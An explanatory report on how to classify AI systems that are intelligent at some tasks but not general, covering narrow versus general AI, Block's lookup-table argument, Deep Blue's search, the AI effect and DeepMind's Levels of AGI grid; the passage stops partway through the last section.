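# AI systems that are intelligent but not generally intelligent: how to classify them, and whether they are progress toward AGI

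## The question, and how AI research came to divide narrow from general systems

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do work for which people need intelligence. Most AI systems built so far are good at one kind of work and useless at nearly everything else. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player and be unable to add up a restaurant bill. Researchers disagree about how to classify such systems, and disagree more sharply about whether building them leads toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks.

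Four systems show the range of cases. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster and more reliably than any person. Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AlphaFold, from the London laboratory DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is a language model that answers questions, writes software and works through long tasks in most subjects people write about.

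This report asks what class each of these systems belongs to and whether building it brought AGI any closer. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. Builders can learn something that AGI will need from an extremely specialised system, and a system that covers many subjects can turn out to be a dead end.

There is no settled name for systems that fall between ordinary software and a mind with human range. This report uses "interestingly intelligent system" as a working label for one that shows real intelligence at some tasks but lacks human breadth. The label has no standard definition, and its boundaries are unclear. A calculator may not qualify, if arithmetic by fixed circuits involves no intelligence, and some people would say that the newest language models are already too general to qualify. Researchers have used the older terms "weak" and "strong", and "narrow"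 and "general", in ways that overlap and sometimes conflict.

### Weak and strong, narrow and general

The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in 1980. Weak AI was the claim that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI was the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind, so that it literally understands things. Searle accepted weak AI but argued against strong AI with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass back sensible answers without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Some writers still use "strong AI" in this sense. Murphy (2018), in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence (2001)*, a roboticist's review of the Steven Spielberg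 film, describes the strong AI hypothesis as the idea that someone could build a robot that "really, truly was thinking".

Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI depends on whether a machine understands, not on how many things it can do. A machine that only played chess would be enough to make strong AI true if it understood chess as a grandmaster does. Doing every job in the economy would not be enough if the machine understood nothing.

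Inside AI research, the meanings of "weak AI" and "strong AI" drifted anyway. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, used "weak AI" for programs that aid human thought and "strong AI" for the effort to mechanise human-level intelligence. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) use "strong AI" similarly in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the collection of research papers that gave AGI its name. When they report how long their colleagues expect AGI to take, they describe those colleagues as believers in the possibility of "strong AI", without discussing whether the machine would understand anything. Readers therefore have to work out each time whether a writer is using the terms to discuss whether a machine has a mind or how wide a range of tasks it can do.

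"Narrow AI" does not have that ambiguity. It means a system that is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, and Goertzel and Pennachin's examples are playing chess, diagnosing diseases and driving cars. Goertzel later gave a practical way to recognise such a system in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023). If the context or specification of its task changes a little, a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure it before it performs as well as it did. A chess program cannot play draughts until somebody gives it the rules and a way of judging positions, while a person who plays chess can learn draughts in an afternoon.

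AGI is harder to define. Goertzel and Pennachin admit that their original definition is loose. It requires a system to have some self-understanding and some control over itself, and to handle many kinds of difficult problem in different settings. The system must also be able to learn its way through new problems that it knew nothing of when its makers built it. Later definitions tend to drop self-understanding but keep the range of problems. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most definitions involve matching people across most or all cognitive tasks, but the exact threshold is in dispute. Goertzel does not think this matters much in practice. He points out that biologists also have no precise definition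 of life, yet they still study viruses.

The fourth term is "human-level AI". jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of this vocabulary, lists Nilsson and John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, among those who preferred it. Goertzel and Pennachin deliberately avoided it. They argued that people are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so "human level" gives no clear standard for a machine that does not work like a human being. Goertzel took up another problem with the term in 2023. Computers already far exceed people at multiplying large numbers, so any machine that at least matched people at every task would far exceed them at many, and "human-level" seems an odd name for it. He proposed "human-capable" instead, meaning at least as able as people in every major respect in which people are intelligent, with no upper limit.

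### From the General Problem Solver to expert systems

The first generation of AI researchers would have had little use for these distinctions, because they sought general intelligence from the beginning. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) lists early programs that played checkers and chess, proved theorems in geometry, solved analogy puzzles from IQ tests and recognised letters of the alphabet. These tasks were specialised, but the programmers hoped to learn from each how reasoning works in general.

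The most direct attempt was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957. It used a method they called means-ends analysis. The program listed the differences between the current state of a problem and the goal, picked the most important one, and looked in a table for an operator (a permitted move) that reduces differences of that kind. If GPS could not yet apply the operator, it made the missing condition a new, smaller goal and ran the same procedure on that. Newell and Simon illustrated the idea with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and a car reduces distance, but the car won't start because its battery is dead. Getting a new battery becomes the goal, and the father works on that first.

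GPS used a general procedure, but people had to supply its knowledge. For each new kind of puzzle, someone had to write down the objects, the operators and the table that matched operators with differences. This was easy for the Tower of Hanoi, which has only three pegs and a stack of discs, and GPS solved such puzzles and proved theorems in elementary logic. Nobody knew how to write the table for running an office or treating a patient. Search was also difficult because the number of possible plans grows rapidly with their length. If ten moves are available at every step, there are a million possible six-step plans and a trillion possible twelve-step plans. A good table reduces the number GPS has to search, but only as far as the person who wrote it understood the problem.

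Expectations ran far ahead of programs like this one. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke", according to Scientific American. Three years later the mathematician James Lighthill, reporting to the body that funded British science, blamed the explosion of possibilities for the field's disappointments, and AI lost most of its British funding. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, writes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2006) that hype and failed predictions followed the first excitement, and that the field turned from large topics to special, practical and manageable problems. He regards that turn as a mistake, but adds that many of his colleagues see it as a sign of maturity.

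The turn changed which kinds of results earned researchers money and standing, and expert systems suited the new criteria. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, define these as systems that reach expert-level performance by using explicit representations of knowledge. The standard example is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s. It advised on antibiotics for serious infections by chaining together several hundred if-then rules drawn from physicians.

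The word "explicit" is important in that definition, and Bobrow and colleagues explain it with a payroll program. Such a program contains a lot of tax law, but its programmers have fixed how it uses that law, so anyone who wanted tax advice from the same knowledge would have to recode it. An expert system keeps its rules separate from the machinery that applies them, so the same rule can serve more than one purpose. This made expert systems more flexible than other software of the time, but only within one subject. A system with rules about infections has no rules about broken legs and cannot detect that they are missing.

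Critics called such systems brittle. Wang, who takes the word from the computer scientist John Holland, connects brittleness to how these programs handle concepts. The designer defines each concept sharply, so that every case either falls under it or does not. This works as long as the domain is simple and does not change, but the system fails in situations the designer did not foresee.

One large project tried to fix brittleness by adding far more hand-entered knowledge. In 1984 Douglas Lenat, a professor at Stanford, started Cyc, a program meant to gain common sense by having people type it in. Nilsson (2010) traces 25 years of the project in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*. Lenat wanted Cyc to have the knowledge that writers leave out because they assume readers have it, so that it could then read on its own. For example, an encyclopedia article may report that Napoleon died on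 St Helena and that Wellington was greatly saddened, leaving the reader to infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. Lenat first estimated that Cyc would need a couple of million general assertions. He later told Nilsson that the number was more like 200 million, at a time when Cyc held somewhat more than five million. Nilsson applauded the effort but reported that Cyc got stuck on some problems that people find easy and that its size made some of its reasoning impractically slow. Cyc aimed at generality when the field mostly rewarded narrower work, and its results did little to encourage other researchers to do the same.

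AI research in this period rewarded incremental progress. Hayes-Roth (1997), a talk published in *Artificial Intelligence* by a veteran of expert systems, held that "a field ought to be able to demonstrate incremental progress". He called this his own value judgment, but thought it fairly typical of people in the field and of those who fund it and condescend to it. Specialised programs meet this standard well because their builders can measure and improve them from year to year. It is much less clear what anyone would measure in a general reasoner that is one tenth finished, so its funders have to take a lot on trust. The field could therefore have shifted toward specialised programs even if researchers still wanted general intelligence, because the specialised work got published and funded.

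### Nilsson's forecast and the employment test

*Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) described the shift while it still shaped the field. AI began with the aim of writing programs that had the general problem-solving abilities of humans. Over the years the emphasis moved to what Nilsson called performance programs, which are highly specialised and competent only in particular areas of expertise. He claimed that AI was at the beginning of another transition, back toward programs of general, humanlike competence, and predicted that these would "use specialized performance programs as tools, much like humans do".

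Under that prediction, specialised programs would be tools for a general program, just as a calculator helps an accountant but can't do the accountant's job. The general program could send chess positions to a chess engine and protein sequences to a structure predictor. Somebody would still have to build the part that decides when to use each tool and whether to trust its output, and adding more specialised programs would not supply that part. Nilsson called general programs of this kind "habile systems", from an old adjective meaning skilful. *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents* (2005) applies the same adjective to agents that use tools, mostly physical ones, and proposes that observing how an agent uses tools is an informative way to evaluate its intelligence.

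Wang reached a similar design from a different starting point. He wanted a single general core, compact and consistent, with specialised methods as its tools. The core would hold a description of each tool's requirements and function, choose one, monitor it as it ran and check the result. When no tool fitted, the core would have to find an adequate solution itself. Wang compares the core to a pair of hands. Someone can build a machine that does any given job better than bare hands, but a collection of such machines does not replace the hands.

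In 1996 Nilsson proposed a test for such a system, which he repeats in his history of the field. The challenge is to build a robot that runs errands in an ordinary office building that has not been adapted for robots. It must do, or learn to do, any task that the people there might reasonably expect from a machine with its sensors and limbs, and it must work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. The occupants know what the robot can sense and move but not what its programmers had in mind, so they will ask for things the programmers never thought of. Nilsson believed that no stock of ready-made programs could cover those requests, and that the robot would need to plan and learn.

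His better-known proposal, from 2005, covers the whole labour market instead of an office building. Nilsson argued in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* that human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks that people do for pay. Under this employment test, one could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines perform acceptably, according to the wording quoted by jasmi.news. Nilsson illustrated the test in lecture slides with a sample of occupations: meeting and convention planner, maid and housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, and computer programmer.

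*What is AGI?* (2013), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, compares Nilsson's employment test with two others. The coffee test, which goes back to a remark by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Goertzel's robot college student test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree. MIRI rates Nilsson's test as the most demanding of the three. It is also the only one scored by degree rather than as a pass or fail. Machines that can do 150 out of a thousand occupations score 15 per cent, and that score can rise from year to year. Nilsson's test therefore gives general intelligence the incremental measure that Hayes-Roth wanted from the field.

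However, a thousand separate programs, each able to do one job, could together score 100 per cent on the employment test without any of them being general. In the same article, Nilsson argued for building a single educable system that could learn any job, rather than automating jobs one by one with special-purpose systems. But the score does not show which approach was used. To measure the breadth of a single system, the test would also have to require that one system does all the jobs.

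The list of occupations also shows the test's age, because it includes hotel cleaning as well as programming. Scientific American, citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, reports that common definitions of AGI stopped covering physical tasks as it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, which a system could achieve without being able to clean a room.

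### Why a separate AGI community formed

Nilsson expected the field as a whole to swing back toward generality. Over the next ten years it mostly did not, and unease grew among people who had joined it for the original goal. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, discusses an observation by the cognitive scientist Robert French about Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. Researchers used to ask what they should do to pass it, but by the 2000s they were asking why they could not. Cohen describes this as a change from hubris to "a gnawing worry that AI is on the wrong track". Minsky said more bluntly in a 2000 interview that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

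Mitchell traces the popularity of the term AGI to some researchers' frustration with their field. They felt that projects like Deep Blue had drawn their colleagues into training computers to master single tasks, and they used the new term to return to AI's original goals.

Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in their book's preface that the work they had collected had no name before, and that they were naming it "artificial general intelligence". People later noticed that the physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997, in an article on the future of AI and nanotechnology. Goertzel recalls choosing the book's title in discussion with several of its contributors, including Wang, and with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. The website jasmi.news dates the coinage to 2002, while Goertzel dates the book to 2005 and its copyright page says 2007. A series of AGI conferences began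 in 2006, and the name spread from there.

These researchers gave partly practical reasons for wanting a name, and they were openly trying to recruit. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that work on general intelligence existed but was scattered and had kept a very low profile, and that a shared name would let the people doing it find one another.

There was also an argument about method, and Wang makes it best. He thinks that if AI went on solving one specific problem after another, nobody could eventually collect the solutions and distil general principles from them. A solution to a specific problem mixes whatever is general in it with tricks that work only in that domain, and the two are very difficult to separate. A designer who starts from general assumptions cannot use those tricks, and so ends up with a different kind of system. Wang has in mind a system that starts without assumptions about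 its domain and becomes an expert by learning, as a child does. He distinguishes this from GPS, which tried to treat all problems in one uniform manner.

Goertzel generalised the point into what he calls the core AGI hypothesis, that making systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is fundamentally different from making systems with narrow scope and a weak one. He reports that most people in the AGI community work from some version of it, but acknowledges that AI researchers as a whole are far from agreeing on whether the boundary is continuous. Nilsson leaned towards continuity. He wrote in his history of AI that acting suitably and with foresight takes many different capabilities, so there are several scales of intelligence, running from smart cameras up to people, with "no particularly sharp discontinuities in any of them".

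Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, was working in AI when the term was introduced, and she remembers it as "a pejorative". In her view, as Scientific American reports it, the label divided the field arbitrarily. People who openly pursued a machine that could do everything humans do were seen as doing meaningful work, while everyone else was seen as wasting effort on limited and therefore frivolous aims. Bryson objects that many of those limited aims, such as teaching a computer to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence.

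The founding book partly supports her view. Goertzel and Pennachin contrast AGI work with "run-of-the-mill" AI research on the first page of their preface, just below their epigraph, Minsky's remark about dumb specialists. That page is hard to read as a neutral division of labour. Wang is more courteous, calling the mainstream work sound science with valuable results, but he says it misses the essence of intelligence.

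Even a rude label can mark a real difference, and whether this one does depends on the core AGI hypothesis. If general systems need different methods, the researchers looking for those methods had good reason to work separately, whatever they thought of their colleagues. If generality emerges gradually from improvements in specialised work, the label mainly distinguished researchers by the conferences they attended. Nobody had the evidence to decide this in 2007. Goertzel notes that until very recently every AI system in practical use was so clearly narrow that no serious researcher claimed otherwise.

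Language models ended that agreement, because neither "narrow" nor "general" described them well. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could discuss more subjects than any one person can, so "narrow" is a strange word for it. Goertzel still put such models in that category, but suggested calling it "closed-scope" instead. On his account, a language model's scope is some part of the tasks that people have demonstrated on the internet. This scope is enormous, but he argues that the model cannot apply what it has learned to very different contexts. He argues that people can, and that this is why the internet is full of things nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago.

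He was judging the models of mid-2023, and his verdict does not automatically apply to GPT-6 Astra. His adjustment shows that "narrow" had two meanings. It can mean that a system does few things, or that it cannot get beyond the things it was built or trained to do. Both were true of Deep Blue, so nobody had to choose between them. Astra is certainly not narrow in the first sense, and whether it is narrow in the second depends on how it performs on tasks unlike any in its training.

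## What separates an intelligent narrow system from an ordinary program

Whether Astra is still narrow depends on where the line between narrow and general intelligence falls. A second line separates intelligent narrow systems from ordinary programs, and it falls somewhere between a pocket calculator and Deep Blue. Both do one thing better than any person, but many people who would call Deep Blue intelligent in some sense would find it absurd to say the same of the calculator. A good criterion for the second line should either explain that reaction or give a reason to drop it.

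### Trying out criteria on the calculator

Minsky's much-quoted definition of AI, from his 1968 book *Semantic Information Processing*, is the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. This definition can be used without saying what intelligence is, because it is enough to recognise which tasks require it in people. But arithmetic is one of those tasks. Until the 1940s "computer" was a job title, and observatories hired people who were good at sums to do the job. Calculators and payroll programs therefore meet the definition too.

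The definition goes wrong because it classifies a machine by how people do its task. A person multiplying two long numbers has to concentrate, remember what to carry and notice slips because people have no organ for multiplication, whereas a calculator has a circuit that does only arithmetic.

A more demanding criterion is whether a system can handle cases that its makers did not list, but even a calculator meets it. A system that handles something new seems to contribute something of its own, unlike a music box, which plays only the tunes pinned onto its cylinder. A calculator that takes eight-digit numbers can multiply about 10<sup>16</sup> different pairs. Checking one pair a second would take engineers more than 300 million years, so nobody can have listed the answers. They didn't need to, because one short rule (multiply digit by digit and carry) covers every pair.

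A stricter criterion would require a system to handle unforeseen kinds of task, as Nilsson did with his office robot. That would exclude the calculator, but also AlphaFold and Deep Blue, which can only play chess. It is therefore a criterion for general systems, and much too strict for separating intelligent narrow systems from ordinary programs.

The calculator's makers already had a procedure that always gives the right answer and is short enough to finish. This suggests a third criterion, that a system belongs in the class if it finds good answers where nobody has such a procedure, either by searching among possibilities or by learning from examples. Chess has a perfect procedure in theory, which is to play out every possible continuation to the end of the game and pick the best move. But Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that there are about 10<sup>120</sup>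 possible games, so no one will ever run it. Deep Blue still found good moves, so it meets this criterion and the calculator does not.

AlphaFold passes because it learned its task. No biologist could write down the steps that lead from an amino acid sequence to a protein's shape, so DeepMind trained the system on shapes that laboratories had measured over decades. Astra also passes, because nobody has a procedure for answering a letter of complaint.

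This criterion has some odd results. Car navigation software fails it, because computer scientists have had a fast, exact method for finding the shortest route since the 1950s. Software that assigns airline crews to flights often passes, because nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best roster, so the program has to search. Yet few people would call a rostering program intelligent. It may be best to accept that the boundary between ordinary programs and intelligent narrow systems is gradual, and that rostering programs are just above it.

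The criterion also depends on what people know. If a mathematician found a short rule for perfect chess, a program that used it would be a sort of calculator, although its moves might be better than Deep Blue's. A machine's classification therefore depends on how it gets its answers as well as on how good they are. Many people have thought that only the answers should count.

### Block's lookup table

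The best-known argument that the method matters comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block described a machine that can give sensible replies to whatever anyone says but has no intelligence. He used it to attack the idea behind the Turing test, which he stated as the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to give such replies.

Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers goes through all of them and keeps those in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent, the programmers imitate a particular person, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. They record the results on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that start with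 that sentence, picks one at random and types out its second line. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that start with those three lines, picks one and types out its fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up.

Block's machine replies sensibly to everything, but it only matches strings of letters. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), credits an earlier sketch of the idea to Shannon and McCarthy in 1956.

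Block rejects the objection that the intelligence of any machine comes from its programmers. He argues that if people build a machine with mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence is its own even though the parents worked hard to produce it. Deep Blue's builders, for example, could not have beaten Kasparov, and they could not have predicted most of the moves that beat him.

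Block also describes a man, Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so in effect they play each other. The moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that Jones himself is intelligent.

Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as stupid if its tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing would be just as elementary. His objection therefore doesn't quite depend on copying. In *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, McDermott (2014) would restrict the argument to tables that are not the work of sentient beings who acted out responses to every possible input. The cosmic accident helps Block here because it meets this restriction, which his team of programmers breaks.

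The best reply to Block is that nobody could build the machine. By his own estimate, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, and an hour's test takes a hundred sentences, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

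Shieber accepts Block's point that a machine could pass the Turing test by looking up stored replies, without being intelligent, but asks what a person could conclude about a real machine that passed. He revises the condition for intelligence to require that a machine can reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He argues that passing the test is evidence both that the machine can reply sensibly and that it does so without such storage.

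Suppose a machine can manage fewer than half of all possible conversations. The chance that it would manage three quarters of a random sample is at most about 1 in 500 for a sample of 100 conversations, and 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. Judges do not choose their questions at random, so the real odds will differ, but luck is not a serious explanation for success in a long series of conversations.

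Physics limits how long a conversation a lookup table can cover. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about five bits of information, so every extra second of talk multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 100,000. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in each Planck volume (a unit vastly smaller than an atom), could hold a table for about 37 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times older, and the store correspondingly larger, the limit would rise by less than a second. It drops to about 27 seconds after allowing for the time that signals take to cross the store. At a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a sphere a mile in radius could hold a table for less than six seconds of conversation.

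Shieber concludes that the memorising machine is not a valid objection to the Turing test. I don't think he has refuted Block, because the two are answering different questions.

Block shows that intelligence does not consist in giving good replies, so it is legitimate to look inside a machine before classifying it. Shieber shows that good replies in a long test with unpredictable questions are strong evidence that the machine contains something better than a lookup table. Block had anticipated the revised condition, which limits storage, and pointed out that such a limit is already a condition on a machine's inner workings.

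It is less clear what that "something better" would have to be. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reports that critics of Searle have given one answer, which is that explaining how a compact program could pass requires supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this very interesting but is reluctant to endorse it as a test of whether a machine has a mind. Block suggests that a hybrid of a smaller table and a set of conversational tricks might do about as well as an ordinary, easily bored person. Shieber's figures, which rule out a pure table, don't rule out every hybrid.

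The physical argument also gets weaker as the task gets narrower. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 positions that can arise in play, so a complete table of perfect replies would fit in a booklet, and perfect play is no evidence of anything more than a table. In chess, programmers have built complete tables for endings with seven pieces or fewer. Deep Blue used smaller tables of this kind and a book of prepared openings, and whenever it took a move from them it was looking up its answer, as Block's machine does. Astra can't be a table, because it holds long conversations on hardware that fits in a building, but it could still have memorised the answer to a particular question.

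### How Deep Blue chose a move

When a position was not in its tables, Deep Blue searched for a move by generating the legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line with an evaluation function, a formula based on things like material and king safety. It then worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move, and played the move that led to the best score it could force.

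A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that checked every possibility six moves ahead for each player would have to score about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> positions. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, so this would have taken it more than 500 years. It avoided most of the work by using alpha-beta search, which stops examining replies to a move once it finds one that makes the move worse than an alternative. If the program tries the best moves first, the same search takes under twenty seconds. Deep Blue typically looked about six moves ahead for each player, and much further along lines of checks and captures.

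The speed came from special hardware. According to the designers' slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, the machine was an IBM supercomputer with 30 nodes and 16 chess chips per node, 480 in total. The designers supplied its chess knowledge, such as the danger of an exposed king, rather than having the machine work it out. The slides say they set out to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and to add terms for every known weakness of chess computers. They tuned the weights with help from grandmasters.

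Deep Blue played chess very differently from Kasparov. According to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001), the machine considered 200 million positions a second and Kasparov considered two. Deep Blue meets the criterion of finding good answers by search, but people supplied almost everything else. Its skill at chess is also separate from any ability to acquire skills, a distinction that the AI researcher François Chollet later made central to his definition of intelligence.

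### What Hofstadter expected from chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a machine like this would never exist. Programs might come to beat everyone at chess, he wrote, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", and one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He thought that real intelligence depends on the ability to step outside a system and look at it as a whole, that chess champions needed this ability, and that nobody could confine it to chess once a program had it.

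After Deep Blue's success, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that, as far as he could remember, the passage had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979. Evidence against it soon appeared. *Computer Chess and Search*, a 1991 survey, describes a play-off for the 1980 computer championship in which Belle, which searched deeply, convincingly beat Chaos, which examined only the moves that looked promising. The survey calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge, and adds that many AI researchers were still slow to accept the idea eleven years later.

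In 1996, after an earlier version of Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He thought no less of Kasparov, but he had concluded that a machine could play chess without the deep thinking that a person has to do.

"Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Douglas Hofstadter says in a profile by James Somers, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He complains that the program explains nothing about how Kasparov sees a chessboard. The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013) quotes him from the same profile as saying that very few people are interested in how human intelligence works. By his standard, a program could outperform people at every task and still be a disappointment if it didn't help explain how they think.

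### The AI effect

AI researchers find reactions like Hofstadter's familiar and rather annoying. They use the term "AI effect" for people's tendency to stop treating a task as a mark of intelligence once a machine can do it. Hofstadter himself had helped make the idea famous. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* includes what he calls Tesler's Theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later said that he had described intelligence, not AI, as whatever machines haven't done yet. Pamela McCorduck similarly observed in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics would say that it wasn't thinking.

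These anecdotes come from people with a stake in the matter. Santoro and Monin (2023) looked for a related effect in five studies with 5,111 participants. They first sorted human attributes into those that people think AI shares, such as using logic or language, and those that people think are distinctively human, such as having a personality or beliefs. In the main experiment, as described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, half of about 800 participants read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the rest read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. All then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes, including morality and relationships.

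This supports part of what Tesler and McCorduck described. The participants rated what is essential to being human, not what takes intelligence. The reported change is that they rated attributes machines lack as more essential, not that they rated logic as less so. Some of them may also have taken "essential" to mean "what sets people apart", in which case news about AI gave them a good reason to revise their answers. A write-up for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, leaves open whether the effect will fade as people get used to AI.

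Experiments on art come closer to showing a demotion. *Moving the Goal Posts*, a preprint, reports that people who had first evaluated a sculpture made by AI put more weight on criteria that apply less well to AI when they then rated a sculpture made by a person. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 people, in which participants liked the same artwork less, considered it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The bias was stronger among those who believed that only humans can be creative.

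### Two reasons to demote a task

People who say "that isn't really intelligence" after a machine succeeds may be defending the idea that humans are special, but they may also have learned from the machine that the task required less intelligence than they had thought. The term "AI effect" covers both reactions, though researchers who complain about it tend to assume the reaction is always defensive. Revising an opinion about chess after seeing how Deep Blue works is no less reasonable than revising an opinion of Jones after seeing how he plays two grandmasters.

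The label experiments isolate defensiveness fairly well, because the artwork stays the same and participants learn nothing about how the AI made it. A label does carry some information, such as how much effort went into the work, but that would not easily explain why the bias was stronger in people who already thought creativity was exclusively human.

Outside the laboratory, the most useful thing to ask a critic is how the system performs the task. A critic who has learned that a task needs less than they thought should be able to describe the method and explain why it doesn't require the ability they once considered necessary. This is easy for chess, where the method is fast search and a hand-tuned formula. The explanation should also have been convincing before the famous success, as the evidence from Belle was seventeen years before Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. The critic should apply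 the same explanation to people. A person who could examine 200 million positions a second would deserve no more credit for insight than Deep Blue does, but Kasparov can't, so his chess is still evidence of thought.

Hofstadter does well on these checks. He had said in advance which ability he thought chess required, and when Deep Blue won without it, he admitted he had been wrong. He also complained that the machine explains nothing about the mind. Somers reports that he had distanced himself from AI over the same issue almost as soon as he entered the field, so he did not invent this standard to avoid giving Deep Blue credit.

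Critics of language models often have a harder time showing that a task doesn't require intelligence. Suppose someone used to think that writing a good essay required intelligence, and now says it doesn't because Astra "only predicts the next word". That describes what Astra was trained to do but doesn't explain how it makes the predictions, just as "it only picks a legal move" doesn't explain how Deep Blue plays chess. Finding the essay almost word for word in the training data would be more convincing, as would showing that the quality collapses when someone slightly changes the question. Evidence like that would justify concluding that Astra didn't need intelligence to write that particular essay. To conclude that essay writing in general doesn't require intelligence, the critic would need an account of Astra's method as complete as the one engineers can give for Deep Blue, and nobody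 has one yet.

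## Classifying systems by how well and how widely they perform

Nobody can yet fully explain how Astra works, so schemes for classifying systems like it are mostly based on results, not method. They distinguish depth, how well a system does a given task, from breadth, the range of tasks on which it reaches a stated standard. Deep Blue had great depth but almost no breadth, while a sensible school-leaver has a lot of breadth but not much depth in most subjects.

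### The Levels of AGI grid

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, proposes an influential scheme of this kind. The paper reviews nine definitions of AGI and concludes that a good one should measure what a system can do, not how it does it. A good definition should also cover both how well and how widely a system performs, not require physical tasks, and mark stages on the way to AGI, much as the car industry grades self-driving cars by level.

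Their grid has six rows for depth and two columns for breadth. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills. Slightly shortened, the grid looks like this:

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
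| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet |

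SHRDLU was a program from around 1970 that followed typed instructions about toy blocks. Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace for small jobs, and it is general only because people do the work.

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A system that writes English, for example, is measured against people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the minimum it must reach on most tasks. A Competent AGI would have to at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but it could be superhuman at some.

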